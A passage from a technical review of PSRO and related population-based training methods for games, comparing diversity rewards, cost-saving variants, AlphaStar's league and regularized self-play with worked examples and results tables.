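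In theory, the method can collect situations by playing against any opponent that uses every action at least occasionally. To save computation, the researchers used the table's equilibrium as the opponent, which makes the distance depend on the opponents again. If a situation never comes up against the equilibrium, differences in how the policies would handle it don't count toward the distance.

With exact training, the method stops only when the population contains an equilibrium of the full game. Ordinary PSRO has the same guarantee, but rectified Nash response does not. Enlarging the hull can leave the population's exploitability unchanged, although Yao and colleagues write that it reduces exploitability. In the game with X, for example, adding scissors to rock and paper enlarges the hull, but exploitability stays at 2/5.

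The next table applies the measures to that choice. Both players' populations start with rock and paper, and the equilibrium of the game restricted to those moves is to play paper. The hull column uses the squared distance between the moves' probabilities because the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite for both scissors and X.

| Move added | Payoff against paper | Expected cardinality | Response diversity | Distance from the hull | Population's exploitability afterwards |
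|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock again | −1 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Paper again | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Scissors | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2/5 |
| X | 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Only X improves the population. Expected cardinality ranks it last, behind the copies, and response diversity ranks it far behind scissors. Distance from the hull is zero for the copies but equal for X and scissors. All three measures reward a policy for being unlike the population, and none measures whether adding it makes the population less exploitable. A larger weight on any of them wouldn't make the oracle choose X here, because scissors scores at least as high as X on all three and has a higher payoff.

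The experiments were more favorable. On the AlphaStar table and in Leduc poker, policy space diversity reached lower exploitability than the other versions of PSRO tested, both for the table's equilibrium and for the least exploitable mixture. In Goofspiel with eight cards, it won 58 per cent of its games against PSRO, 64 per cent against rectified Nash response and 63 per cent against Pipeline PSRO, which trains several responses in parallel. The best value of λ was usually above zero but differed between games, and the researchers give no rule for choosing it.

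### Global PSRO

Global PSRO, from Zhang and colleagues, uses diversity only to produce candidates. It trains candidate responses to mixtures from different solvers, then adds the one that leaves the population least exploitable, along with the opponent it trained to test that response.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mixture has a single best response, all mixtures close enough to it have the same best response. The possible mixtures therefore divide into regions, and the method needs only one mixture from a region to find the best response for that region. In the example with rock and paper, X is the best response only to mixtures that play rock between 30 and 40 per cent of the time.

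If the method chose the share of rock at random, each mixture would have a one in ten chance of leading to X, so it would need 29 mixtures for a 95 per cent chance of finding X at least once. Using different solvers can help, because the least exploitable mixture of rock and paper plays rock a third of the time, which is within the range that leads to X. The method can't choose X if no mixture in the pool leads to it.

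Training that many responses takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates, each round requires training ten responses and ten opponents to test them, but adds only two policies to the population. To reduce the computation, Zhang and colleagues train one network for all the candidates, with an extra input that specifies which candidate to play, and they do the same for the opponents. They also adjust the exploitability estimates so that errors affect the choice less.

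With exact best responses, Global PSRO always reaches an equilibrium if PSRO with an ordinary solver does, provided that the pool always includes that solver's mixture and that ties go to that solver's candidate. Global PSRO also outperforms earlier versions of PSRO when each method gets the same amount of play. This is a stricter test than giving each method the same number of rounds, because a round of Global PSRO involves much more training.

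### Gains at equal cost

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct check on whether the diversity rewards themselves produce the gains, because they added each reward to the same base method. In their test game, each player chose a point on a plane with nine humps. The payoff rewarded points close to the humps, and the humps also beat one another in cycles. Every method ran for 50 rounds. The table also gives each population's guaranteed payoff, the most that its best mixture could earn against an opponent trained to beat it, with 5 or 25 training steps per opponent policy:

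| Method | Exploitability | Guaranteed payoff, weaker opponent | Guaranteed payoff, stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 | −0.021 | −0.546 |
| Rectified Nash response | 0.549 | −0.021 | −0.546 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.132 | 0.402 | −0.125 |
| Pipeline PSRO with behavioral diversity | 0.411 | 0.402 | −0.126 |
| Pipeline PSRO with response diversity | 0.138 | 0.404 | −0.124 |
| Pipeline PSRO with both | 0.133 | 0.405 | −0.122 |
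| Expected cardinality | 0.132 | 0.405 | −0.123 |

Pipeline PSRO, which has no diversity reward, was as hard to exploit as the best method that had one. Liu and colleagues consider the guaranteed payoff the fairer measure and emphasize that their method did best on it, but the diversity rewards raised it by only about 0.003, while the gap between PSRO and Pipeline PSRO was over 0.4.

Perez Nieves and colleagues had used a similar game with seven humps, in which PSRO failed and their own method reached zero exploitability. They attributed the difference to diversity. The later results show that a method can do well in this kind of game without a diversity reward, so beating PSRO there is weak evidence that such a reward helps.

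Giving each method the same number of rounds also hides some of the computation that training for diversity requires. Behavioral diversity needs an extra network, response diversity needs the new policy's results against many opponents during training, and policy space diversity needs comparisons with sampled mixtures. The football test is a better comparison because it gave every method the same number of training steps, but even there the researchers had to tune the reward weights. They describe this tuning as extensive, and each weight they tried took another training run.

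The choice mattered a great deal. In the game with humps, too large a weight on a single diversity reward raised exploitability from about 0.15 to 0.63. The football results for response diversity alone show the same sensitivity:

| Weight on response diversity | Wins against self-play | Wins against PSRO | Wins against rectified Nash response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 48% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 61% | 74% |
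| 1.0 | 62% | 49% | 65% |

Response diversity beat PSRO at only one of the three weights tested, 0.5. PSRO has no such weight to tune.

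## What does a growing meta-game cost, and how is the cost cut?

PSRO uses practice games both to train new policies and to fill in the payoff table. The number of training games is usually the same in every round, but the table needs more games each time because there are more opponents to play.

Suppose each of n players ends a round with K policies. The round has added Kⁿ − (K − 1)ⁿ profiles to the table, because every profile with at least one new policy is missing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, give the example of four players with ten policies each. The last round adds 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 profiles, which at 1,000 games per profile take about 3.4 million games, while one response usually takes about 10,000 games to train. The next table extends the example to other numbers of players and counts one training run for each player:

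| Players | New profiles in the tenth round | Games to fill the table | Games to train the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 271 | 271,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 3,439 | 3,439,000 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 468,559 | 468,559,000 | 60,000 |

The comparison also depends on how many games researchers play per profile. With two players, a round adds 2K − 1 profiles and trains two policies, so filling the table takes more games than training once K exceeds roughly the number of training games per policy divided by the number of games per profile. With 10,000 training games per policy and 1,000 games per profile, this happens at the 11th policy. Smith and colleagues typically played only 30 games per profile, which would delay it to the 334th policy but makes the entries much noisier. For a three-player game, they played only three games per profile. If each policy took a million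 games to train, training would still take more games for the first thousand policies, even with 1,000 games per profile. *Simulation-Free PSRO* calls simulation the main bottleneck, but its experiments use small card games, in which policies train quickly.

Training also wastes games because a response that starts from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behavior that earlier policies already had, as Lanctot and colleagues point out. Better solvers and diversity rewards are meant to reduce the number of policies needed, a problem Bighashdel and colleagues call strategy exploration. Other methods reduce the work of training each policy or adding it to the table.

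### Training several policies at once

Lanctot and colleagues proposed deep cognitive hierarchies in 2017 as a parallel method, and used it for their laser tag results. Researchers choose the number of levels, K, in advance and start one process for each of the n players at each level, for a total of nK. Policies at level 0 act at random, and policies at each higher level train against a mixture of the opponents' lower-level policies. Each process regularly saves its policy and mixture to a shared disk and loads the others' latest saved versions, which are slightly out of date.

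Each process keeps a running average of what every policy in its mixture earns, updates it one game at a time, and shifts weight toward the policies that earn more, so no process has to store a payoff table. A full table for six players with ten policies each has a million profiles, while the hierarchy has 60 processes that each hold 60 policies, for a total of 3,600 copies. With two players the method saves no memory, because the table has 100 profiles and the hierarchy holds 400 copies. Each copy is a neural network, which takes far more space than a payoff.

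The speedup makes training less stable. McAleer and colleagues found that deep cognitive hierarchies almost never reached an equilibrium in random games, even with exact best responses. Randomness in computing the equilibrium of the lower levels can change a policy's best response after the policy has settled, and every level above must then change too. Gradually lowering the learning rate solved this but could make training slow. Researchers must also guess how many levels a game needs, and McAleer and colleagues expected a large game to need hundreds of processes.

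Their own method, Pipeline PSRO, avoids the instability by freezing policies in order:

1. Several policies train at the same time. The lowest one trains against the equilibrium of the finished policies.
2. Each policy above it trains against the equilibrium of the finished policies and the unfinished ones below it.
3. When the lowest policy stops improving, the method freezes it, fills in its missing payoffs and starts a new policy at the top.

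In Pipeline PSRO, the lowest policy always faces fixed opponents, so with an exact oracle the method is equivalent to double oracle and reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The higher policies only get a head start. Their opponents keep changing, so McAleer and colleagues expect the speed-up to be less than proportional to the number of processes. In Leduc poker with three processes, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler method in which all three trained against the same mixture.

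They also tested it on Barrage Stratego, a board game with about 10⁵⁰ possible lines of play. Each player secretly places eight pieces on a ten-by-ten board and wins by capturing the opponent's flag or leaving the opponent without a move. To avoid training two populations, they trained policies that could play either side. After 820,000 games, the population won 81 per cent of its games against the program Asmodeus, 70 per cent against Celsius, 69 per cent against Vixen and 65 per cent against Celsius1.1. These were all the programs that could play the game, but McAleer and colleagues note that such programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players. New responses won by smaller margins as training went on, which suggests that exploitability was falling, but these margins give only a lower bound on it.

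### One network for the whole population

Pipeline PSRO reduces wall-clock training time, but each policy still learns the basic skills separately. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) instead represents the whole population with a single neural network. The network takes as input the player's observations and the mixture of opponents it should respond to, and each mixture defines a policy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first policy always plays rock. If the input puts all the weight on that policy, the network learns to play paper, which becomes the second policy. If the input puts all the weight on the second policy, the network learns to play scissors.

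All the policies keep training together, so researchers don't have to decide when each one is finished. The solver also determines the number of policies. A new policy is added only if the latest one gets some weight in the equilibrium, because otherwise the next mixture would be the same as the last and would define the same policy. In running-with-scissors, where players collect hidden stocks of rock, paper and scissors and then confront each other, the population stopped growing at 12 policies even when the limit was higher.

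To test whether skills transfer, the researchers trained new policies against fixed mixtures of policies from this game. Some started from random weights, while others started with the trained network's perception and memory parts. Both kinds learned to beat a mixture of the first two policies, though those that started from random weights learned more slowly. Against a mixture of the first four or seven, the policies that started from random weights failed even after long training, while those with transferred parts succeeded. A population of eight policies in one network also beat populations of eight from ordinary PSRO, including versions with twice as much training.

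A second network learns to estimate the payoff table from the value estimates that training already produces, so researchers can update the equilibrium without simulating every pair of policies. Like other predicted entries, these estimates have no error bound.

Sharing weights creates a problem because training one policy can change another. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which one player announces left, middle or right and the other earns a reward for choosing something else. If the first player always announces left, the second learns how to answer left but not middle or right. Those untrained answers can drift while the network learns other things, so the first player's best response keeps changing and training may never settle.

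The solution is to train one round at a time against a frozen copy of the network. The shared network learns to imitate each new response while continuing to imitate the frozen copy's older policies. If it imitates perfectly, the method is equivalent to joint PSRO and reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This holds for any number of players, and payoffs need not sum to zero. In six small games, the method approached such an equilibrium about as fast as joint PSRO with exact best responses, and in some it represented up to 64 policies per player.

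The researchers also tested it on a four-player game of capture the flag, in which two teams see only part of the map. One network learned eight successive strategies. As a check, the researchers trained six separate policies against the population's mixture at each round. The best of these improved on the mixture in each of the first five rounds, but none did in the sixth. Policies that started from random weights stopped finding improvements after the third round, so an ordinary run that trained every response from scratch would have stopped too early.

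Predicting the payoffs removes the simulations, but the method still has to solve a table with an entry for every profile. Four players have 4,096 profiles with eight policies each and almost 17 million with 64 each.

*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) trains the same network to respond to any mixture of the population, not only those the solver chooses. During training, a random mixture sometimes replaces the solver's. In a five-card version of Goofspiel, the network earned close to the best possible payoff against arbitrary mixtures. Training on random mixtures took no extra computation and produced stronger populations.

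### Reusing what earlier responses learned

Smith and colleagues' Mixed-Oracles method saves training games without sharing a network. Each round, it trains a response only to the opponent's newest policy and keeps the responses from earlier rounds. Each response includes a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action. To respond to a mixture of opponent policies, the method averages these estimates, weighted by the probability of each policy, and plays the action with the highest average.

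Suppose the opponent plays rock or paper with equal probability. Against rock, the values are 1 for paper, 0 for rock and −1 for scissors. Against paper, they are 0 for paper, −1 for rock and 1 for scissors. The averages are 1/2 for paper, −1/2 for rock and 0 for scissors, so the method correctly plays paper without any new training.

The average can be a poor guide in a longer game. In the earlier example of ten rounds against an opponent who always plays rock or always plays paper, a policy with memory earns 9.5 on average. The combined policy keeps its original weights, so it plays paper every round and earns only 5. Weights that changed with the opponent's behavior would solve this, but Smith and colleagues used fixed weights in their experiments.

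In a small apple-harvesting game, Mixed-Oracles needed about half as many rounds as PSRO and a quarter of the training games, and its solution had about 30 per cent less regret. In Leduc poker, it found a comparable solution with far less training. The researchers measured regret only against policies from these runs and a separate set of test policies, so the true regret may be higher. Mixed-Oracles works only for two players, and it still fills the whole payoff table. Mixed-Opponents, which combines the opponents' value functions into a single opponent, also works with more players. In a three-player version of the harvesting game, it matched PSRO in half the time.

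Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, found that Mixed-Oracles ended up more exploitable than self-play on random games with 120 strategies and also did poorly on the table of 888 AlphaStar players. They suspect that combining old responses reduces exploration.

### Using training games instead of a table

Efficient PSRO works much like Anytime PSRO, which another group developed at about the same time. The new policy and the mixture of opponents it faces adapt to each other during training. Adjusting the mixture requires only the new policy's average result against each opponent, which the training games already provide. With 100 opponents, the method uses 100 averages instead of a table with 10,000 entries.

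When a new policy joins the population, the mixture needs an extra weight. Efficient PSRO chooses starting weights that keep roughly the same payoff as the previous mixture, instead of restarting from an even mixture. It also continues training the previous response instead of using a new network, and trains several responses in parallel, as Pipeline PSRO does.

Zhou and colleagues report that on Kuhn and Leduc poker, efficient PSRO reached about the same exploitability as other versions of PSRO more than 50 times faster, and with less than a tenth of the games used by versions without parallel training. They used a single machine with 64 processors and two graphics cards. The reduction in games follows almost directly from the settings. Training 100 policies with 10,000 games each takes 1 million games, and filling a table of 10,000 entries with 1,000 games each takes another 10 million,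 so removing the table cuts the total from 11 million to 1 million. With 100 games per entry, removing the table would only halve the total.

The 50-fold speed-up also depends on parallel training. In a game with seven humps on a plane, efficient PSRO found the centers of all seven within 50 rounds, but without parallel training it found none. The method works only for two-player games.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* addresses a further problem. As the population grows, a fixed number of training games has to cover more opponents, so the estimates for each one become less accurate. The method therefore keeps a limited number of policies, called a dynamic window, and removes one whenever a new one would exceed the limit:

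1. During training, record the new policy's results against every policy in the window.
2. Use these results as a new row in a rough payoff table, and reverse their signs to fill in the new column.
3. Sort the policies into Nash clusters, the groups of similar strength that Czarnecki and colleagues used to study spinning tops.
4. Remove the policy with the least weight in the weakest cluster.

The table is rough because the new policy was still changing while it played those games. Removing the policy with the worst average would be simpler, but it could remove the only policy that beats a strong opponent. In Leduc poker, removing policies at random and keeping all of them both gave much worse results.

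With a window of 30 policies, ordinary PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. These 2026 speedups, measured on a desktop processor, are much smaller than the 50-fold figure, but the method trains its responses one at a time. Quality didn't suffer in these tests. In Leduc poker, the method was slightly less exploitable than policy space diversity and clearly less exploitable than the other methods. It also had the lowest exploitability in two-player Goofspiel. In the three-player game, the researchers compared playing strength instead because exploitability required too much computation.

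These quality scores favor the method in one respect, because the researchers computed exploitability from the Nash equilibrium of each method's final set of policies. Finding that equilibrium requires accurate payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that methods without a full payoff table usually have to output some other strategy, which may be more exploitable.

The paper also offers a proof that PSRO with a limited population always settles, as long as it removes only policies that the equilibrium doesn't use. But the proof relies on the sum of the players' payoffs increasing over time, and in a zero-sum game that sum is always zero. Rock-paper-scissors with a window of two policies is a counterexample. If the window contains rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, so training adds scissors and the window drops rock. The equilibrium is then to play scissors, so training adds rock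 and the window drops paper, and the cycle repeats. A window of 30 makes cycling less likely but doesn't rule it out in a game with longer cycles.

### Working without a payoff table

The methods differ in where they get the payoffs:

| Method | What it saves | Source of the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep cognitive hierarchies | Waiting time and the table | Running averages from games during training |
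| Pipeline PSRO | Waiting time | Full simulation |
| Neural population learning | Relearning skills and simulating the table | A network's predictions |
| Mixed-Oracles | Training games | Full simulation |
| Efficient PSRO | Waiting time and the table | The new policy's training games |
| Dynamic window | Most of the table | Rough results for the policies in the window |

Without a table, researchers know how each new policy did against its opponents while it was learning, but not how the finished policies do against one another. They can't compute a Nash equilibrium, an α-Rank distribution or Nash clusters for the population, look for cycles in it, or change the solution concept later without playing more games. The 2ε lemma also has no entries to apply to. With the full table of AlphaStar players, researchers have studied the shape of StarCraft and tested new solvers and diversity measures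 without training another player.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the loss may matter less if the only goal is a strong final strategy. With perfect training, efficient PSRO would find the least exploitable mixture of the population's policies, which is no more exploitable than the equilibrium of the full table. Imperfect training removes that guarantee, as it does for Anytime PSRO.

Researchers can also fill the table at the end of the run, but this doesn't save any games by itself, because ordinary PSRO simulates each profile only once. At 1,000 games per profile, two populations of 100 policies need 10 million games either way. A limited window does save games, since two windows of 30 policies have only 900 profiles and need 900,000 games. The resulting table is accurate, but it leaves out every policy that the window removed.

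## Do growing populations beat training a single policy?

Researchers can avoid computing a payoff table by training a single policy against itself and keeping only the final version. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes game training as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy by reinforcement learning, and the outer loop decides which opponents that policy meets. PSRO and related methods differ from one another mainly in the outer loop. In plain self-play the outer loop does nothing, because the only opponent is the current policy. Researchers disagree about whether the outer loop achieves anything that a well-tuned inner loop couldn't achieve alone.

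### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is the best-known case for an outer loop. StarCraft II has three races, called Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network for each race to imitate people, using 971,000 replays by players in the top 22 per cent. Twelve agents then started from these networks and trained at the same time by reinforcement learning. Each regularly added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to a shared pool called the league. The agents had three roles:

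- Three main agents, one per race, were the policies that the researchers wanted to end up with. They spent 35 per cent of their games on self-play, 50 per cent on all past players in the league, and 15 per cent on past main exploiters and on older main players that they could no longer beat. They never restarted.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents and played only against them and their past versions. An exploiter joined the league when it beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or when its time ran out. It then restarted from the imitation network.
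- Six league exploiters played everyone in the league, looking for strategies that no player could beat. After joining the league, they had a 25 per cent chance of restarting.

An exploiter can be a poor all-round player as long as it finds a strategy that works against its targets, so that the main agents have to learn to counter it.

The league matched agents with past players by a rule called prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is the agent's chance of beating a player, the rule draws that player with a probability proportional to f(x). The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors opponents that the agent loses to, and p sets how strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favors opponents near their own level. For a league of three players and p = 2, the rules give:

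| Agent's win rate against the player | Even mixture | Favoring hard opponents | Favoring level opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule matters most when a strategy is rare but dangerous. Suppose an agent beats 99 players 90 per cent of the time and always loses to a hundredth. Under fictitious play, the agent would face that player in only 1 per cent of its games and would lose little by ignoring it. With p = 2, the league raises that share to about half.

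PSRO would choose opponents by solving the payoff table. The league also kept a running estimate of the table, but it chose opponents using only the learning agent's own win rates. Suppose the league holds rock, paper and scissors, and the agent always plays rock. With p = 1 and a tie counted as half a win, the agent meets paper two-thirds of the time, rock a third of the time, and scissors never. PSRO with a Nash solver would choose each a third of the time, regardless of which agent was learning. Vinyals and colleagues calculated equilibria of the league, but only to analyze the training.

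The league's rule for choosing opponents is also the reverse of rectified Nash response, which drops the opponents that beat a policy. The league instead drops those an agent always beats, and it trains exploiters to find weaknesses.

### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of each part by removing it. They used one map, Protoss against Protoss, and a limit of 10¹⁰ training steps. The first comparison changed which agents were in the league:

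| Agents in the league | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters made the main agents stronger, and they improved the league as a whole even more. The second comparison kept only main agents and changed how they chose opponents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

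| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of past players | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, favoring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hard past players | 1,540 | 71% |

In this test, most of the strength came from self-play, which on its own scored within 21 points of the best method. Training only against past players scored far lower. But the self-play agent forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions, and adding past players to the training prevented this.

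Human data made a larger difference than either. An agent trained without it reached a rating of 149, while one that started from the imitation network and was rewarded for staying close to human play reached 1,540. The imitation network was rated 936 before any reinforcement learning.

The full run used 384 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. The final agents then played on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, with limits on their speed and on what they could see. They reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings placed them in Grandmaster, the game's top league, and above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The imitation network alone had ranked above 84 per cent.

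AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the ratings therefore don't directly measure how well someone could exploit it over repeated games. The comparisons with self-play used the smaller setting, so they don't show how well self-play would have done with all of AlphaStar's computation.

### Regularized self-play

Plain self-play spirals outward in the disc game, but a small change to the training objective can stop this. Suppose each step moves the policy by η times the gradient of its payoff, and a penalty of strength α also pulls it back toward the center. Each step then multiplies its distance from the center by

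√((1 − ηα)² + η²).

With a step size of η = 0.1 and no penalty, the distance to the equilibrium grows by 0.5 per cent per step. Adding a penalty of α = 0.1 makes it shrink by 0.5 per cent per step, and the policy spirals into the equilibrium. If η rises to 0.5 while α stays at 0.1, the distance grows by 7 per cent per step, so the penalty works only if the steps are small enough.

In most games the penalty is an entropy bonus, a reward for playing more randomly. The bonus also changes the policy that self-play converges to. In the game where X beats rock, paper and scissors by 2/5 each, self-play with an entropy bonus of strength α converges to a policy that plays X e^(0.4/α) times as often as each of the other moves. With α = 0.2, the policy plays X 71 per cent of the time and has an exploitability of 0.12. With α = 0.05, it plays X 99.9 per cent of the time and has an exploitability of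 0.0004. Researchers can therefore start with a strong bonus and large steps, then reduce both.

Magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm from 2023, puts the parts into a single update. As *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* presents it, the next policy maximizes

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The first term is the average value of the policy's actions. The second penalizes distance from a reference policy ρ, usually uniformly random play, and the third penalizes distance from the current policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, have long included similar parts. PPO, one of the most widely used, has an entropy bonus and a limit on the size of each update.

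Some theory supports this. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy gradient method trained by self-play gets close to an equilibrium of the regularized game in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means the guarantee covers the best policy produced during the run, not necessarily the last.

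### Measuring exploitability in larger games

Researchers had long used PPO as a weak baseline in games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods* tested the opposite hypothesis, that a properly tuned policy gradient method does at least as well as deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization. The test needed games large enough to be interesting but small enough to compute exact best responses. The five it used have millions of decision situations, compared with 936 in Leduc poker:

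| Game | Decision situations | First player's payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In the "dark" and "phantom" games, players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell may choose another, but in the "abrupt" versions the player loses the turn.

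The researchers measured exploitability as

[max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2,

where J is the first player's average payoff. This is half of NashConv, and equals what a worst-case opponent earns when it plays each side half the time. In Dark Hex, for example, the first player can always win. If a first player's policy can be held to 0.5, and the second player's policy can always be beaten, the pair's exploitability is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

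The researchers tested seven algorithms on every game, with 50 settings per algorithm and three random seeds per setting, for 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five settings for each algorithm on each game with ten new seeds, for another 1,750. Each run lasted 10 million steps. The three generic policy gradient methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, performed best, with about equal results. PSRO did poorly in both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and in Abrupt Dark Hex. In ordinary Dark Hex it found an equilibrium in some runs but not others. Direct matches between the trained policies gave much the same ranking.

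Tuning partly explains why this result was surprising. The best entropy bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01, so earlier researchers who ran PPO with the defaults would have seen it fail. They also rarely had exact measurements of exploitability, since earlier calculations typically covered games about 100,000 times smaller, according to MIT News' *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*.

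The result is limited evidence against populations. The experiment included only the original PSRO, not the later versions that train against better mixtures or reuse old networks. Four of the five games are similar, and preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps. PSRO's oracle was a DQN, which learns the values of actions, and it trained a separate network for each side, while the policy gradient methods trained one network for both sides. So the comparison can't separate the effect of the population from the effect of the oracle.

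One calculation in the same paper does isolate the outer loop. The researchers ran fictitious play with exact best responses for 512 rounds. Its exploitability was still 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex, 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, while every version of counterfactual regret minimization reached 0.03 or less. Fictitious play mixes its hundreds of complete policies evenly. Equilibrium weights might have done better, but the paper doesn't include exact double oracle, which uses them.

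### Stratego

Stratego tests single policies on a much larger scale. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's type only when that piece fights. Each player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play, without search, using a regularized method that settles near an equilibrium instead of circling it. DeepMind (2022) reported that it reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this was a weak test. By then, most strong players had left the site, and its final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses.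 In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also learned by self-play without a population. The researchers began training with strong regularization and large updates, then reduced both over time. When they weakened the regularization too quickly, the policy improved rapidly, then stopped exploring and often became easy to exploit. During play, Ataraxos also searches by guessing the hidden pieces with a second network, trying out candidate moves in simulated games, and adjusting its policy for the current move.

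Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win and draw, which made this a harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous matches. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long it took. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games and DeepNash from about 5.5 billion. Both methods train a single policy, so the saving did not come from giving up a population.

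Search accounts for some of Ataraxos's strength, raising its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. But in Barrage, the version with eight pieces each, the network beat three of the four top-ranked players without search. It had 29 wins and 17 losses against the fourth-ranked player, 36 and 12 against the third, and 26 and 21 against Niemeijer, then ranked first. At full Stratego, Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each of the four older programs that Pipeline PSRO had played at Barrage. Pipeline PSRO beat them less often, but it played a different version of the game and the amounts of training were very different, so comparing the results gives little evidence about whether a population helps.

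### Evidence from 2026

Generals.io is a simpler strategy game than StarCraft. Players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture the opponent's base. They see only the cells next to their territory. An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid imitated experts, used extra hand-designed rewards and trained against a population. It reached the top 25 on the public ranking for one-on-one games.

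The 2026 agent dropped all three. It trains only against its current self, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, plus PPO's entropy bonus. Training starts with the two bases close together, because a random player almost never finds a distant base, and moves them apart as the agent improves. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

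Straka and colleagues also found that the best policy to deploy was a running average of the network's weights over training, not the latest version. The average smooths out sudden changes between updates. A population also combines old policies through its meta-strategy, but it keeps them separate and can use them as opponents.

The new agent had a much faster simulator and a different network as well, so the comparison with its predecessor doesn't show what dropping the population did by itself. It does show that a population isn't necessary for superhuman play in this game. Nor does a population explain the cost of the earlier systems:

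| System | Opponents during training | Hardware for reinforcement learning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | League of past players and exploiters | 384 TPUs | 44 days |
| DeepNash (2022) | Itself | 1,024 TPU nodes | 2–3 months |
| Ataraxos (2025) | Itself | 16 GPUs | 1 week |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | Itself | 4 GPUs | 1 week |

DeepNash trained a single policy but used more machines for longer than AlphaStar's whole league. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both used simulators that run on GPUs at millions of steps per second, and trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This filtering cut the time per update by a factor of 2.5 for Ataraxos and 2 for the Generals.io agent. A population method could also use GPU simulators and this filtering.

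Some results favor populations. In the football test by Liu, Jia and colleagues, a population trained for diversity beat self-play after the same amount of training, although it beat ordinary PSRO by even more. Global PSRO and Simulation-Free PSRO, both from 2026, improved on earlier versions of PSRO, but those comparisons don't show how they would do against a policy gradient method with a well-chosen entropy bonus.

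### What one policy leaves out

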